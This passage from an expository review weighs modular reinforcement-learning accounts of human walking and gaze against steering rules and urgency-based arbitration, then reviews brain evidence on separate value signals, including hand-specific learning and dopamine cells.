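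More data might not settle the question either, because fully informed Sarsa modules under the summed-value rule behave exactly like a single learner. The modules of Zhang and colleagues differ because they make the egocentric assumption, meaning that each values an object as if the walker were going straight to it. A person who used such values might hesitate between several targets, unlike a person with accurate joint values. Zhang and colleagues did not look for such hesitation.

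Simple steering rules are a second rival. In 2003 Brett Fajen and William Warren described walking with equations in which a goal pulls on the walker's heading and obstacles push it away, with a push that fades exponentially with distance. Rothkopf and Ballard object that these forces have no clear meaning as costs or benefits, and that the equations have no term for reward, so a researcher who made some targets more valuable would have to refit them. But they concede that the two kinds of model produce qualitatively similar paths, which isn't surprising, since r γ^d also fades exponentially with distance. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the attracting and repelling fields that robot planners use, but they did not fit a steering model to their walkers, so the 2018 results don't favour modules over steering rules.

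People might also deal with the most urgent goal first. If they always put obstacles before targets, the instruction to avoid obstacles should reduce the number of targets they collect. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the instruction made only a small difference. This is weak evidence against a strict ranking, because targets and obstacles may rarely have required opposite moves. Urgency explains gaze better. Johnson's driving model gives a module the next look when its uncertainty has grown too large for its priority, without calculating the value of any action. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether arbiters other than the sum would explain human choices better.

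Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, describe natural behaviour as planning under uncertainty. In one experiment they review, people searched an irregular shape for a hidden target and could make either one or two eye movements. With two, they often began with a look that was less likely to find the target by itself but made the pair more likely to succeed. Sprague and Ballard's formula considers only the next look, so it can't produce such a sequence. In another experiment, people watched two places for brief events and behaved as if each gaze shift carried a penalty of about 1.55% in detection probability. The virtual walker has no such penalty, and a designer could easily add one to the formula, but planning several looks ahead would require a new calculation. Neither experiment had competing goals, so they don't show whether people plan with one joint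 model or within separate modules.

### Separate value signals in the brain

Behaviour alone can't show whether a brain stores separate values, so some researchers have looked for them in brain activity. In 2009 Samuel Gershman, Bijan Pesaran and Nathaniel Daw asked people to make a choice with each hand at the same time and rewarded each hand separately. A learning model with separate values for each hand described the choices better than one with a single value for each pair of movements. If each hand has four options, the first model has 8 values to learn and the second has 16. Brain scans showed the same division between the hands in areas involved in learning from reward.

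Rothkopf and Ballard cite this experiment as direct evidence for modules. It does show that the brain can split values when a task splits cleanly. But it did not involve arbitration, because each hand could do what was best for its own reward, whereas a walker's goals have to share one pair of legs.

Other evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release when reward is better than expected. The activity of these cells resembles the error term in the Q-learning and Sarsa updates. The classic theory holds that they all signal the same error, but recordings have since shown that the cells differ a good deal. In 2024 Rachel Lee, Daw and colleagues proposed that each cell signals the error for a different feature of the animal's situation. In their theory the cells share a single reward and split only the prediction of that reward, so the system is closer to one learner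 with a divided estimate than to a set of modules with competing drives.

In the same year, Beren Millidge, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed a model closer to modular learning, in which the brain learns separate values for rewards such as food and water, then adds them up with weights that depend on the animal's current needs. If they are right, individual dopamine cells should respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. They found some support for this when they reanalysed recordings from monkeys, but the data set was small.

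Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine cells in mice discount future reward at different rates. A brain with such cells could give obstacles a lower discount factor than targets, as walkers seem to in the model fits. But the experiment did not link any rate to a specific goal, and a single learner could also use several rates to predict when one reward will arrive.
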